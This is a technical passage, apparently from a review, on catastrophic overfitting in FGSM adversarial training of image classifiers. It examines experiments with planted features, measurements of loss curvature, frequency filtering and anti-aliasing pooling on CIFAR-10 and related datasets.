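| Well below the budget | About the same as on unmodified data | About the same as on unmodified data |
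| Near the budget | Almost 100% once $\beta$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ | Falls to zero |
| Well above the budget | Almost 100% | High |

Weak patterns make almost no difference. Strong patterns make the task easy, because the pattern reveals the label and the attacker can't erase it. At intermediate strengths, the network surprisingly ends up with no robustness, even though the photographs, labels and training method are the same as in the runs that stay robust, and the pattern makes the images easier to classify.

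The other two budgets don't show this contrast. At 2/255, the network doesn't collapse at any value of $\beta$, and its accuracy under PGD follows the same trend as its clean accuracy. At 8/255, it collapses for most values of $\beta$, but it also collapses without a planted feature, as it later did in Pan's runs. Planting a feature is therefore informative only at budgets where the network doesn't collapse on the original data.

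Whether 6/255 is such a budget depends on the training set-up, since Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's plain FGSM training collapsed with a step of that size. A 30-epoch run at 6/255 might already be close to collapse, and if so, the planted pattern could simply make the collapse happen sooner. This objection is weaker at 4/255, which is half the budget at which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' own unmodified runs collapse.

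Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues initially described their result as a "causal link" between the structure of the data and the collapse, but in the journal version they wrote more cautiously of a "link". The Stronger wording seems fair for the modified datasets, since changing only the pattern's strength determines whether the collapse occurs. But this doesn't show that the original CIFAR-10 images cause the collapse at 8/255 in the same way. Those images might contain natural features that play the same role as the planted ones, or the process might be different.

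### Why strengths near the budget are special

A pattern can predict the label perfectly and still be too weak to withstand an attack. To show when this happens, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues analyse a simplified problem with two classes, $y = \pm 1$, and a single pattern $u$. They add the pattern to images of one class and subtract it from images of the other:

$$\tilde{x} = x + y\beta u.$$

The original images and the pattern all have Euclidean length 1. A linear classifier $h$ looks only for the pattern, by taking the sign of the image's projection onto it:

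$$h(\tilde{x}) = \mathrm{sign}(u^\top \tilde{x}), \qquad u^\top \tilde{x} = u^\top x + y\beta.$$

The term $y\beta$ always has the correct sign, but $u^\top x$ may not, because it measures how much the original photograph resembles the pattern or its inverse. Let $\gamma$ be the largest possible size of this overlap, so that $-\gamma \le u^\top x \le \gamma$.

Their first proposition deals with clean images. If $\beta > \gamma$, the overlap can never outweigh the pattern, so the classifier is always right.

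The second proposition deals with attacks that may change the image by a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon$. Since $u$ has length 1, the distance from an image to the decision boundary is

$$|u^\top x + y\beta| \ge \beta - \gamma.$$

The classifier is therefore robust up to a radius of $\beta - \gamma$. Put the other way round, robustness at a budget of $\varepsilon$ requires

$$\beta \ge \varepsilon + \gamma.$$

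Suppose the overlap can be as large as $\gamma = 0.3$ and the pattern has strength $\beta = 0.5$. In the worst case, an image of class $+1$ has an overlap of $-0.3$, which leaves a projection of $0.2$. The classifier still labels this image and every other image correctly, but an attacker can push the projection below zero with a perturbation longer than $0.2$. Robustness at a budget of $0.3$ would require a pattern strength of at least $0.6$. At $0.5$, a classifier can be robust at that budget only if it also uses other information in the image.

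A pattern with strength between $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon + \gamma$ is therefore enough for clean accuracy but not for robust accuracy. In the example with a budget of $0.3$, this range is $0.3$ to $0.6$. Below the range, the photograph can outweigh the pattern, which fits the finding that networks largely ignore weak patterns. Above it, a network can be robust by using the pattern alone.

The propositions use Euclidean distance, but the main experiments limit the change to each pixel value. The same argument still works if the classifier multiplies each pixel value by the pattern's $+1$ or $-1$ and averages the results. Planting the pattern shifts this average by exactly $\beta$ in the correct direction, and an attacker can shift it back by at most $\varepsilon$. The overlap $\gamma$ is here the average's largest possible absolute value on an unmodified photograph, and the condition for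 robustness is again $\beta \ge \varepsilon + \gamma$.

This explains how an attacker with a budget of only 6/255 can reverse a pattern of strength 8/255. One such pattern brightens the left half of an image and darkens the right. If the overlap were zero, the attack would still leave 2/255 of the pattern's signal. But if the right half of a photograph is already 10/255 brighter than the left, which is a modest difference, the overlap is $-5/255$, because each half differs from the image's mean by 5/255. That leaves only 3/255 of the pattern's signal, which the attacker can easily reverse.

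Many photographs have larger differences in brightness than this, enough to make the averaging classifier fail even without an attack. Trained networks still reach nearly perfect clean accuracy at a strength of 8/255, so they must detect the patterns in a better way, perhaps by responding to the sharp edges between blocks. The propositions therefore explain why there is a range of strengths where the pattern is useful but fragile, though they do not give the exact limits of that range for a real network.

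The propositions show that a robust network in this range has to use the photograph as well as the pattern. They don't predict a collapse. PGD training at the same strength and budget stays robust, so a useful but fragile pattern isn't enough by itself to cause one.

### What the network relies on

To find out whether trained networks do combine the two, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues built three test sets from the same CIFAR-10 photographs. They set the pattern strength to 8/255 for training and the adversarial training budget to 6/255.

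The planted test set gives each photograph the pattern for its true class, as in training. The original test set has no patterns. The shuffled test set gives each photograph a pattern that belongs to another class, using a fixed permutation $\pi$ of the labels:

$$\tilde{x}^{(\pi)} = x + \beta\, v(\pi(y)).$$

All cat photographs might carry the dog pattern, for example, but the correct answer would still be "cat".

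A network that uses only the photograph should do equally well on all three sets. One that uses only the pattern should be almost perfect on the planted set, no better than chance (10%) on the original set, and close to 0% on the shuffled set, where the pattern always indicates the wrong class. A score well below 10% on the shuffled set is therefore strong evidence that a network is using the pattern. A network that uses both should score highest on the planted set and keep some accuracy on the other two.

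The table summarises accuracy on clean images. The last two rows come from further FGSM runs with weaker and stronger patterns.

| Training | $\beta$ | Planted | Original | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (no attack) | 8/255 | Close to perfect | Near chance | Almost 0% |
| PGD-10 | 8/255 | Highest of the three | Above chance | Above chance |
| FGSM, before collapse | 8/255 | Highest of the three | Above chance | Above chance |
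| FGSM, after collapse | 8/255 | High | Drops | Drops |
| FGSM | 2/255 | Same as the others | Same as the others | Same as the others |
| FGSM | 20/255 | Almost perfect | Very low | Close to 0% |

When trained without an attack, the network learns the pattern and almost nothing about the photographs, because the pattern already gives nearly perfect accuracy. PGD training produces a network that uses both, as expected from the propositions. This network can sometimes get the right answer from the photograph even when the pattern points to the wrong class.

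FGSM training starts like PGD training and ends like standard training. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues put the switch at about epoch 8 of 30 in the journal version and at epoch 10 in the earlier workshop version. Accuracy under PGD on the planted set suddenly falls to zero, while clean accuracy stays high. At the same time, both clean and robust accuracy drop on the original and shuffled sets.

The network was already using the fragile planted pattern before the collapse, so the collapse cannot have been caused by the network suddenly learning it. At around epoch 8, the network's answers stopped depending on the photographs. Accuracy on the planted set alone would not reveal this change, because the pattern is enough to keep that accuracy high.

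The runs at other pattern strengths support this reading. At 2/255, the network scores the same whether the pattern is correct, absent or wrong, so it must be using the photographs. At 20/255, it follows the pattern almost every time and is robust on the planted set, so a network can rely on the pattern alone and still be robust if the pattern is strong enough. At 8/255, a network that also relies on the pattern alone has no robustness.

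These tests show only what the network's final answers depend on. The network could still encode information about the photograph that its last layer doesn't use. Also, every training image has a pattern and the original test images don't, so part of the drop on the original test set could come from the missing pattern rather than from any loss of information about photographs. The shuffled set helps address this because its images contain the same kind of patterns as the training images.

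Standard training on images with planted features closely resembles training on "unlearnable" data. To make a dataset unlearnable, someone adds small label-dependent patterns to every image before release, so that a network trained on the dataset learns the patterns and does badly on unmodified images. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, treat catastrophic overfitting as a weaker form of the same problem, in which the attack produces the patterns.

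An ordinary collapse looks different at first because clean accuracy survives it, whereas the planted experiment ends with poor accuracy on the original photographs. When Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on unmodified CIFAR-10 with RS-FGSM, the collapsed network scored 0.00% under PGD-10 but classified 80.80% of clean test images correctly, up from 54.69% at its most robust checkpoint.

The two results are easier to reconcile if the fragile features in the ordinary case occur naturally in the photographs. Clean CIFAR-10 test images would then correspond to the planted test set, where accuracy also stays high after a collapse. The ordinary case has no equivalent of the original test set, because nobody can remove exactly those features from the photographs. High clean accuracy after an ordinary collapse therefore doesn't show that the network still uses everything it had learned.

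*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) measured how far a network relies on features that several classes share. During fast adversarial training on unmodified CIFAR-10, the score fell to 2.1 after the collapse, which the researchers interpret as the loss of almost all the shared features the network had learned. This resembles the loss of photographic information in the planted experiment, but the measurement doesn't show whether losing those features causes the collapse or results from it.

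### Other datasets, patterns and norms

The effect isn't specific to CIFAR-10. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the experiment in several other settings, each time choosing a perturbation budget at which training on unmodified images stays robust.

| Setting | Budget used | Unmodified data collapses at | Planted data collapses when |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 6/255 | $\beta$ is slightly below $\varepsilon$ |
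| SVHN | 4/255 | 6/255 | $\beta$ is near $\varepsilon$ |
| CIFAR-10, random patterns | 6/255 | 8/255 | $\beta$ is near $\varepsilon$ |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean ($\ell_2$) attack | 1.5 | About 2 | $\beta$ is near $\varepsilon$ |

SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, with the ten digits as its classes. The networks trained on it for 15 epochs instead of 30. For CIFAR-100, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used the 100 cosine patterns with the lowest frequencies. On CIFAR-100, collapse begins at strengths slightly below the budget, whereas in the main CIFAR-10 experiments it was clearest slightly above. The budget is therefore a rough guide to which strengths cause collapse, and the exact range varies with the dataset.

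Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' original evidence came from one architecture and very small images. In the journal version, they added experiments on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes. They also induced the collapse in a WideResNet, a residual network with more channels in each layer.

The random patterns test whether the collapse depends on using cosine waves. Each of the ten classes received a random arrangement of $+1$ and $-1$ values, redrawn for each of the three seeds. The collapse occurred at about the same strength as before. Random patterns overlap with photographs much less than slow cosine waves do. A rough calculation puts their typical overlap with a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, at only 1/255 to 2/255. So a collapse doesn't seem to require much overlap, although it no longer occurred when Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed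 from the photographs everything that overlapped with the cosine patterns.

The Euclidean version limits the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value. Its one-step attack moves along the loss gradient itself, without taking the sign,

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x \ell(x,y;\theta)}{\|\nabla_x \ell(x,y;\theta)\|_2},$$

so pixels with larger gradients change more. The patterns have length 1 in this version, which again puts $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ on the same scale. At a budget of $1.5$, planted patterns caused a collapse. The evidence is weaker than in the main experiments, however, because the networks had little robustness to lose. Accuracy under PGD peaked at only around 20%.

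No pattern strength tested caused a collapse at a Euclidean budget of $1$. Perturbation length alone can't explain why this budget was safe. A Euclidean length of $1$ is equivalent to moving every pixel value by about 4.6/255, and in the main experiments planted patterns had already caused a collapse at 4/255.

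## How planted features lead to collapse

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose a sequence of events to explain why planted patterns lead to a collapse under FGSM training but not under PGD training. To become robust, the network has to combine the pattern with harder features of the photographs, which makes the loss less linear. Once the loss curves too sharply, FGSM stops finding harmful perturbations, so training no longer penalises the network for being fragile. The network then goes back to relying on the pattern alone, which is enough to classify unperturbed images. FGSM training does not correct this as long as the curvature stays high.

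The results on the planted, original and shuffled test sets support the beginning and the end of this sequence. They don't show whether combining the pattern with the photograph raises the curvature, or whether the curvature makes FGSM ineffective.

### Why a robust classifier may need extra features

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove for an artificial dataset that an accurate classifier can be much simpler than a robust one. In a small version of this dataset, each example consists of a number $t$ and two bits. The label is 1 if $t$ is positive and 0 if $t$ is negative, but the size of $t$ depends on whether the bits match.

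| Bits | Label 0 | Label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching (00 or 11) | $t = -0.1$ | $t = 0.5$ |
| Different (01 or 10) | $t = -0.5$ | $t = 0.1$ |

All four combinations are equally common. The sign of $t$ always gives the right label, so it is enough for ordinary training. If an attacker can change $t$ and each bit by up to 0.2, the values $-0.5$ and $0.5$ keep their signs, but the attacker can move both $-0.1$ and $0.1$ to zero, where $t$ gives no information about the label.

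When $t$ is close to zero, matching bits mean label 0 and different bits mean label 1. The attacker can raise a 0 to at most 0.2 and lower a 1 to at least 0.8, so the two bit values remain distinguishable. A robust rule is therefore to use the sign of $t$ when $t$ is more than 0.2 away from zero, and to compare the bits otherwise.

Comparing the bits is harder than checking the sign of $t$. Neither bit alone predicts the label, since each row of the table contains both labels equally often. A linear classifier can't compare the bits. If the four possible pairs are the corners of a square, the matching pairs lie on one diagonal and the different pairs on the other, and no straight line separates them. The simplest polynomial that compares the bits is $b_1 + b_2 - 2b_1b_2$, which has degree 2.

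The full theorem replaces the two bits with $k$ relevant bits among a larger number of irrelevant bits. The robust rule has to determine whether an odd number of the relevant bits are 1, which takes a polynomial of degree $k$. The accurate but fragile classifier is still a single threshold on $t$, however large $k$ is.

So robustness can require extra, non-linear features. But the theorem doesn't involve FGSM or gradient descent, and a network trained with PGD would need those features just as much. The theorem therefore can't explain why only FGSM training collapses.

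The theorem and the curvature measurements also concern different properties. In the theorem, "non-linear" refers to the degree of a polynomial over the whole input space, whereas curvature describes the loss near one image. The robust rule in the example is non-linear overall, but its output stays the same within the attacker's reach of each data point. A network could therefore need complicated features without having a sharply curved loss near its training images. Whether real networks develop such a loss is an empirical question.

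### Two phases of curvature

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had a reason to expect that combining features would increase curvature. Earlier research on normally trained networks had found that the loss curves most along the directions that the network uses to tell classes apart. To check this during adversarial training, they chose 100 fixed training images and tracked the average of the largest Hessian eigenvalue:

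$$\bar\lambda_{\max} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{n=1}^{100} \lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2\,\ell(\tilde{x}_n, y_n;\theta)\big).$$

The pattern strength was 8/255 and the training budget 6/255, the same settings as for the three test sets.

Curvature rose steeply at first under both FGSM and PGD training. It levelled off after about the tenth epoch under PGD, but around the same epoch it jumped under FGSM and kept rising until accuracy under the training attack reached its maximum. By the end of training, the FGSM network's curvature was 100 times the PGD network's.

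The early rise in curvature also occurs with PGD training, so it can't be a side effect of using a one-step attack. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute it to the network learning to combine the pattern with the photographs. The later explosion happens only with FGSM. PGD perturbations can reach the high losses that curvature creates, and training on them pushes those losses back down. FGSM perturbations miss these losses, so nothing in the training objective limits the curvature.

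The objective can even favour more curvature. FGSM training lowers the loss on FGSM-perturbed images, and the network can do this by making those perturbations harmless. This would explain the second phase without reference to combining features. The data would still be needed to explain how the network first gets close enough to that solution.

An early rise in curvature doesn't always lead to collapse. With patterns of strength 2/255, which the network largely ignores, the curvature also rose during FGSM training at the same budget, but then remained stable. With patterns of strength 20/255, which are strong enough for the network to be robust using them alone, the curvature rose much less. The curvature exploded only at the intermediate strength.

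### Removing the overlap

To test whether the interaction between pattern and photograph causes the collapse, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues built a dataset without that interaction. Before planting the pattern, they removed from each photograph everything that lay in the directions of the planted patterns:

$$\tilde{x}^{\perp} = P_{\mathcal{V}^{\perp}}(x) + \beta\,v(y).$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of patterns for all classes, and $P_{\mathcal{V}^{\perp}}$ projects the image onto the directions orthogonal to all of them. For example, if one pattern brightens the left half of an image and darkens the right, the projection gives the two halves of every photograph the same average brightness. Any difference in average brightness between the halves of a training image then comes from the planted pattern.

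FGSM training never collapsed on these images at budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 or 8/255, with pattern strengths up to about 10/255. The network used only the photograph when the pattern was weaker than the budget and only the pattern when it was stronger. With a pattern strength of 8/255 and a budget of 6/255, curvature stayed low throughout both FGSM and PGD training.

The simplified two-class problem from the previous section suggests why the overlap would matter. A classifier that uses only the pattern withstands the attack on an image if

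$$y\,u^\top x + \beta > \varepsilon.$$

The overlap term $y\,u^\top x$ lies between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. The attacker can reverse the pattern on every image if $\beta$ is below $\varepsilon - \gamma$, and on none if $\beta$ is above $\varepsilon + \gamma$. Between these limits, the attacker can reverse it on some images but not others, so the network gains from using the pattern and the photograph together. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, this happens when $\beta$ is between 0.2 and 0.4.

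Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove only the upper limit, but the whole range fits their experiments well. It is centred on the budget, roughly where they found collapses. When $\gamma = 0$, the range has zero width, and the network should switch from using the photograph to using the pattern at $\beta = \varepsilon$, as it did after the projection. The projected images still contain a pattern that is perfectly predictive and, below the budget, fully reversible. A useful but fragile feature is therefore not enough to cause a collapse, even under FGSM training.

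The collapses with random patterns are compatible with the same argument. Even the patterns' small typical overlap of 1/255 to 2/255 would leave a range of strengths, 2/255 to 4/255 wide, in which combining the two sources of information helps.

The projection is an imperfect control, though, because it changes the photographs as well as the overlap. For CIFAR-10 it removes only ten of the 3,072 directions in which an image can vary, but those ten are low-frequency directions, which carry a lot of a photograph's content.

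The results at 8/255 suggest that this matters. Training on unmodified CIFAR-10 images collapses at that budget, and weak planted patterns barely affect training. Yet training on the projected images didn't collapse at 8/255, even when the pattern was weak. Presumably, removing part of the photographs prevented the collapse. The missing part may have contained natural features that were easy to learn but fragile, which would support the account. Or removing so much of the variation may have made training at a large budget more stable. Projecting out random patterns instead would be a cleaner test, because it would leave the photographs almost unchanged.

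The curvature result is also open to another reading. The table compares the FGSM runs at a budget of 6/255.

| Images | $\beta$ | What the network uses | Curvature | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 2/255 | Photograph | Rises early, then stays stable | No |
| Planted | 8/255 | Both at first, then mainly the pattern | Rises early, then explodes | Yes |
| Planted | 20/255 | Mainly the pattern | Rises much less | No |
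| Planted after projection | 8/255 | Pattern | Stays low | No |

Curvature rose clearly in the two runs where the network learned from the photographs, and it stayed lower in the two where the planted pattern was enough. So the cause could be learning to classify photographs under attack, whether or not the network combines them with anything else. The run at 2/255 supports this, because the network made almost no use of the planted pattern and its curvature still rose. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute that rise to the network combining different natural features within the photographs. That may be right, but nobody can list those features or remove them one at a time, so the explanation is much harder to test than the claim about planted patterns.

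Measuring the curvature on projected images with a pattern weaker than the budget would be more informative. In that run, the network has to learn the photographs but gains nothing by combining them with the pattern, so low curvature would be good evidence that combining the two raises curvature.

### What a linear probe recovers

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used linear probes to find out whether a collapsed network still encodes information about the photographs. They took networks trained on planted images, recorded the outputs of the layer before the classification layer, and trained a logistic regression on those outputs to classify the original CIFAR-10 images. Logistic regression is a linear classifier, so it does well only if the network has already separated the classes.

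With PGD training, probe accuracy grew steadily, following a path similar to that of the curvature. With FGSM training, it grew at the same rate until the collapse and then declined. For networks trained on projected images, it stayed low throughout, as expected if learning the photographs did not help those networks.

The test-set results alone don't rule out that only the final layer stopped using the photographs. If that were the case, the probes would have done as well as before. They did worse, so some of the loss happens before the final layer.

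But the loss is partial. The plotted accuracies lie roughly between 50% and 70%, while chance is 10%, so a linear classifier can still identify a large share of the original images from a collapsed network's features. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues write that the network "forgets" the information from the photographs, but that word is a little too strong. Probes on untrained networks usually beat chance as well, so the change in accuracy over time is more informative than its level.

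Before the collapse, curvature and probe accuracy rise together. Afterwards, probe accuracy falls while curvature stays very high. If curvature were only a by-product of learning good features, it should have fallen too. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues infer that after the collapse, curvature's role is to keep FGSM ineffective. The probe results are consistent with this inference but can't confirm it, because both measurements come from the same runs and the experiment never varies one while holding the other fixed.

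### FGSM perturbations after the collapse

The perturbations show more directly how the attack fails. Early in FGSM training, at epoch 4, they clearly contained the patterns, mixed with some noise from the photographs, so the attack was changing the feature that the network relied on. After the collapse, the perturbations no longer contained the patterns, even though the network relied on the patterns more than before. In the journal version, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues add that the perturbations shifted to high frequencies, meaning detail that alternates over short distances.

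A rough calculation shows how harmless such a perturbation is to the planted pattern. For the averaging classifier from the previous section, a perturbation of 6/255 that exactly opposes the pattern shifts the average over all 3,072 pixel values by 6/255. If the perturbation's signs are unrelated to the pattern, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is

$$\frac{6/255}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx \frac{0.1}{255}.$$

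A pattern of strength 8/255 would survive almost unchanged. Fine alternating detail behaves similarly, because neighbouring changes cancel within each large block. In effect, the FGSM-perturbed images become ordinary labelled images with some added noise. Training on them resembles training without an attack, which on these data also produces a network that relies on the pattern.

The collapsed network resembled a normally trained one only in part. Adversarial perturbations for a normally trained network usually point along directions that distinguish the classes. In the collapsed network, not even the PGD perturbations did, though they still fooled it. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues instead trained with PGD on the same images, both attacks produced perturbations that resembled the planted patterns, early and late in training.

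An attacker could weaken or reverse the planted pattern, but the successful attacks did not. They look more like "adversarial bugs", which use no feature of the data. The fragile pattern may therefore help cause the collapse without being the weakness that PGD later uses.

It is also unsettled whether the collapsed network learns from an almost unattacked image. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, 2023) argues that the network instead learns to recognise information in the perturbation, while channels that respond to the data become suppressed.

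### Preventing the collapse without changing the data

If curvature is a necessary step between the planted pattern and the collapse, keeping the loss close to linear should prevent the collapse even when the pattern is present. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this with GradAlign (Andriushchenko and Flammarion's gradient-alignment penalty) and N-FGSM (a variant of FGSM with larger starting noise). In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge Aranda (2022) found that N-FGSM matches or beats GradAlign on ordinary datasets and runs three times as fast.

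GradAlign and N-FGSM also prevented collapse on planted data, but for some pattern strengths GradAlign needed a heavier penalty than usual, and N-FGSM needed more noise. The photographs, labels and patterns were the same as in the runs that collapsed, so the network still needed to combine the pattern with the photograph. This did not lead to collapse when the methods kept the curvature low.

GradAlign provides better evidence about curvature than N-FGSM because it controls local linearity. N-FGSM also changes the size and variety of the training perturbations, so its success has several possible explanations. A very strong GradAlign penalty could also limit what the network learns, as may have happened in the Tiny ImageNet experiment by Kim and colleagues.

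The amount of regularisation needed depends on the data as well as the perturbation budget, so a setting tuned on CIFAR-10 may fail on images with a different mix of easy and hard features. Medical images or product photographs could easily contain the equivalent of a planted pattern, such as a scanner mark or a background that correlates with the label.

Checking for a collapse can be harder on larger images. On ImageNet-100, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that even PGD missed a vulnerability that AutoAttack exposed. Like FGSM, PGD relies on gradients, so it can fail when the loss surface is irregular enough, while AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients. The difference between FGSM and PGD is therefore one of degree, since taking more steps helps only while the gradients remain informative. High accuracy under PGD is also weaker evidence that a network is robust on ImageNet-100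 than on CIFAR-10.

### Does a preference for easy features explain anything?

The proposed sequence begins and ends with what Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call a "preference of the network" for features that are easy to learn. They say the network learns these features first, adds harder ones because robustness requires them, and returns to the easy ones when robustness no longer requires the harder ones. By itself, the claim that the network returns to easy features nearly restates the observation that accuracy on the original photographs drops after a collapse.

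The training gradients partly explain this. While FGSM works, a network that relies only on the pattern gets many perturbed training images wrong, and the resulting gradients strengthen its use of the photographs. When FGSM fails, the pattern gives nearly perfect accuracy on the perturbed images too. The loss is then small, so the gradients do little to maintain the harder features.

This explains why training stops reinforcing those features but not why they decay. A network could keep features it no longer needs, and the probes show that it keeps some of them. The cause might be weight decay, a standard penalty that shrinks weights during training, or the large weight changes during the collapse. To find out, one could train a healthy network with PGD on planted images, switch off the attack partway through, and measure accuracy on the shuffled test set. A gradual fall in accuracy would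 mean that losing the robustness requirement is enough to cause the decay, but if accuracy held up, something specific to the collapse must destroy the harder features.

The account also doesn't offer a way to calculate how much curvature FGSM can tolerate, or explain why training reaches that limit at epoch 8 or 10. A feedback loop would make the change sudden, because more curvature weakens FGSM, and a weaker FGSM restrains curvature less. But the rise in curvature, the jump in accuracy under the training attack and the decline in probe accuracy all occur around the same epoch, so the curves can't show which came first. Establishing the order would require measurements every few batches, like those Pan later made on ordinary CIFAR-10.

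The claim that networks prefer easy features can be tested on planted data. The experimenters know which feature is easy before any collapse because they built it to be linearly separable, and ordinary training confirmed that the network learns it and almost nothing else. If the claim is right, a collapsed network should rely on this feature and not on the photographs, and it did. Nobody has an independent list of easy features for unmodified photographs, and calling whatever survives a collapse "easy" would make the claim true by definition.

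## Evidence from unmodified images

The planting experiment shows that a fragile feature can cause a collapse, but ordinary training images have no planted pattern. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues still argue that features are the most likely cause of catastrophic overfitting in general, partly because ordinary and planted collapses follow a similar course. On unmodified CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, curvature rose at almost the same rate under FGSM and PGD training during the first epochs, then levelled off under PGD and exploded under FGSM. Another reason is that GradAlign and N-FGSM prevent both kinds of collapse.

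A planted pattern might cause a different failure from ordinary catastrophic overfitting, because it is unlike anything in a natural photograph. It is identical in every image of a class, has a fixed strength, and always indicates the right label. Planted collapses can also be harder to prevent. On ImageNet-100 even PGD missed them, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues say nobody had seen in an ordinary collapse. They interpret this as a stronger form of the same problem, but it is also consistent with a different problem.

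The shared remedies don't show which explanation is right, because a method that keeps FGSM effective should prevent any collapse in which FGSM stops working, whatever the original cause. Experiments that change the natural content of the images are more informative.

### Removing high frequencies

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed the finest detail from CIFAR-10 by keeping only the lowest-frequency cosine waves in each image, then trained networks on the result. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under 50-step PGD.

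| Budget | Images | FGSM training: clean (%) | FGSM training: under PGD (%) | PGD training: clean (%) | PGD training: under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Original | 85.6 | 0.0 | 80.9 | 50.6 |
| 8/255 | Filtered | 81.1 | 47.0 | 80.3 | 49.7 |
| 16/255 | Original | 76.3 | 0.0 | 68.0 | 29.2 |
| 16/255 | Filtered | 78.6 | 0.0 | 66.9 | 28.4 |

At 8/255, filtering the images prevented the collapse and brought FGSM training within three points of PGD training. Removing only a few of the highest frequencies was enough. Filtering lowered the robust accuracy of PGD-trained networks by less than a point, so the removed detail had contributed little to robust classification, as expected of fragile features, even though its presence makes FGSM training fail.

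This experiment is the closest anyone has come to removing fragile features from natural images, but it has no control for the effect of removing information in general. The earlier projection experiment, which removed low frequencies instead, also avoided a collapse at 8/255. Either photographs contain fragile features at both low and high frequencies, or 8/255 is close enough to the limit of FGSM training that many ways of simplifying the images would prevent a collapse.

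### Aliasing inside the network

High frequencies can also cause trouble inside a network. Convolutional networks repeatedly shrink their feature maps, the grids of values that each layer produces, often by keeping every second value in each direction. A row containing $+1, -1, +1, -1$ then becomes $+1, +1$, the same result as for a row of constant $+1$s. This confusion of fast patterns with slow ones, called aliasing, occurs when the kept values are too far apart to capture the fastest pattern, which takes more than two samples per cycle. A tiny alternating perturbation can therefore reach the later layers as a broad change in the image.

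In *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022) found that aliasing increased during FGSM training when catastrophic overfitting occurred. They replaced the shrinking step with one that removes aliasing completely. The new step splits the feature map into waves with a Fourier transform, discards the upper half of the frequencies in each direction, and transforms the rest back into a smaller map. It has no settings to tune and made each training epoch about 26% longer.

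After 300 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 with one-step perturbations at a budget of 8/255, a PreActResNet18 with ordinary downsampling had 0.16% accuracy under 50-step PGD, while one with FrequencyLowCut pooling had 38.41%. Two methods that blur the feature map before downsampling, which reduces aliasing without eliminating it, reached only 1.33% and 0.23%. A wavelet-based method reached 12.13%. On a WideResNet, FrequencyLowCut pooling reached 39.48%, while every alternative ended below 1%.

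These results suggest that aliasing has to disappear entirely, but another experiment in the same work suggests otherwise. To see whether the network was missing useful detail, Grabinski and colleagues added the ordinary shrunken feature map to the filtered one. This restores the aliased signal, yet accuracy under PGD was still 38.30%. A reliable low-frequency signal may therefore matter more than the absence of aliasing. Removing aliasing also provides little robustness by itself. Without adversarial training, the new pooling raised accuracy under a very small PGD attack (1/255) only from 7.15% to 10.00%.

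Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the pooling experiment with their own training protocol and reached 45.9% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. They also tried 16/255, a budget Grabinski and colleagues had not used for training, and accuracy fell to 0.0%.

### The failure at 16/255

High frequencies do not appear to be the only cause of collapse, because removing them did not prevent it at every budget. At 16/255, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues still saw collapse when they filtered the images, however much detail they removed, and when they filtered the feature maps. The earlier evidence from planted patterns also supports this conclusion, since most of the patterns were broad, low-frequency blocks and they still caused collapses.

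Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that the remaining features may be robust at 8/255 but not at 16/255. This follows from the definition of a non-robust feature, which depends on the attacker's budget. If two regions differ in brightness by 20/255, an attacker who can change each region by up to 8/255 must leave a difference of at least 4/255, while an attacker with a budget of 16/255 can reverse the difference.

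This explanation could fit almost any result, because whenever a filter fails, one can say that some other fragile feature remained. It would be testable if someone measured which features a larger budget makes fragile, removed those too, and predicted in advance whether FGSM training would collapse.

The curvature account can explain the failure without new features. Doubling the budget can quadruple the error in FGSM's linear approximation, so a network trained on filtered images could have a loss that is close enough to linear for a step of 8/255 but not for one of 16/255. But this doesn't explain why filtering helps at 8/255. The two accounts are compatible if the content of the images influences how much curvature develops and the budget determines how much curvature makes FGSM fail.

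### Images with large gradients

Leaving out whole images is another way to change the data without planting anything. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how sensitive the loss was to small changes in each one. They trained a ResNet-18 with RS-FGSM for $N = 30$ epochs, with a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, which did not cause a collapse. For each image $x_i$, they averaged the length of the loss gradient over all epochs:

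$$GN(x_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big\|\nabla_x \ell(\tilde{x}_i^{\,j}, y_i;\theta)\big\|_2,$$

where $\tilde{x}_i^{\,j}$ is the random starting point for that image in epoch $j$.

They then trained a new network with a step of 14/255 to provoke a collapse. The loss surface became distorted first around the 10% of images with the largest gradients, where the loss peaked partway to the edge of the allowed range. It was less distorted around the 10% with the smallest gradients.

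Huang and colleagues trained separate networks on only the 20%, 30% or 40% of images with the smallest or largest gradients. All networks received the same number of updates, and the classes stayed roughly balanced. With a step size of 10/255, none collapsed. As the step size increased, the networks trained on large-gradient images collapsed first. They found the same contrast with ATTA, a method that starts each perturbation from the previous epoch's result. At a budget of 12/255 and step sizes of 15/255 and 18/255, all the networks trained on large-gradient images collapsed and none of those trained on small-gradient images did.

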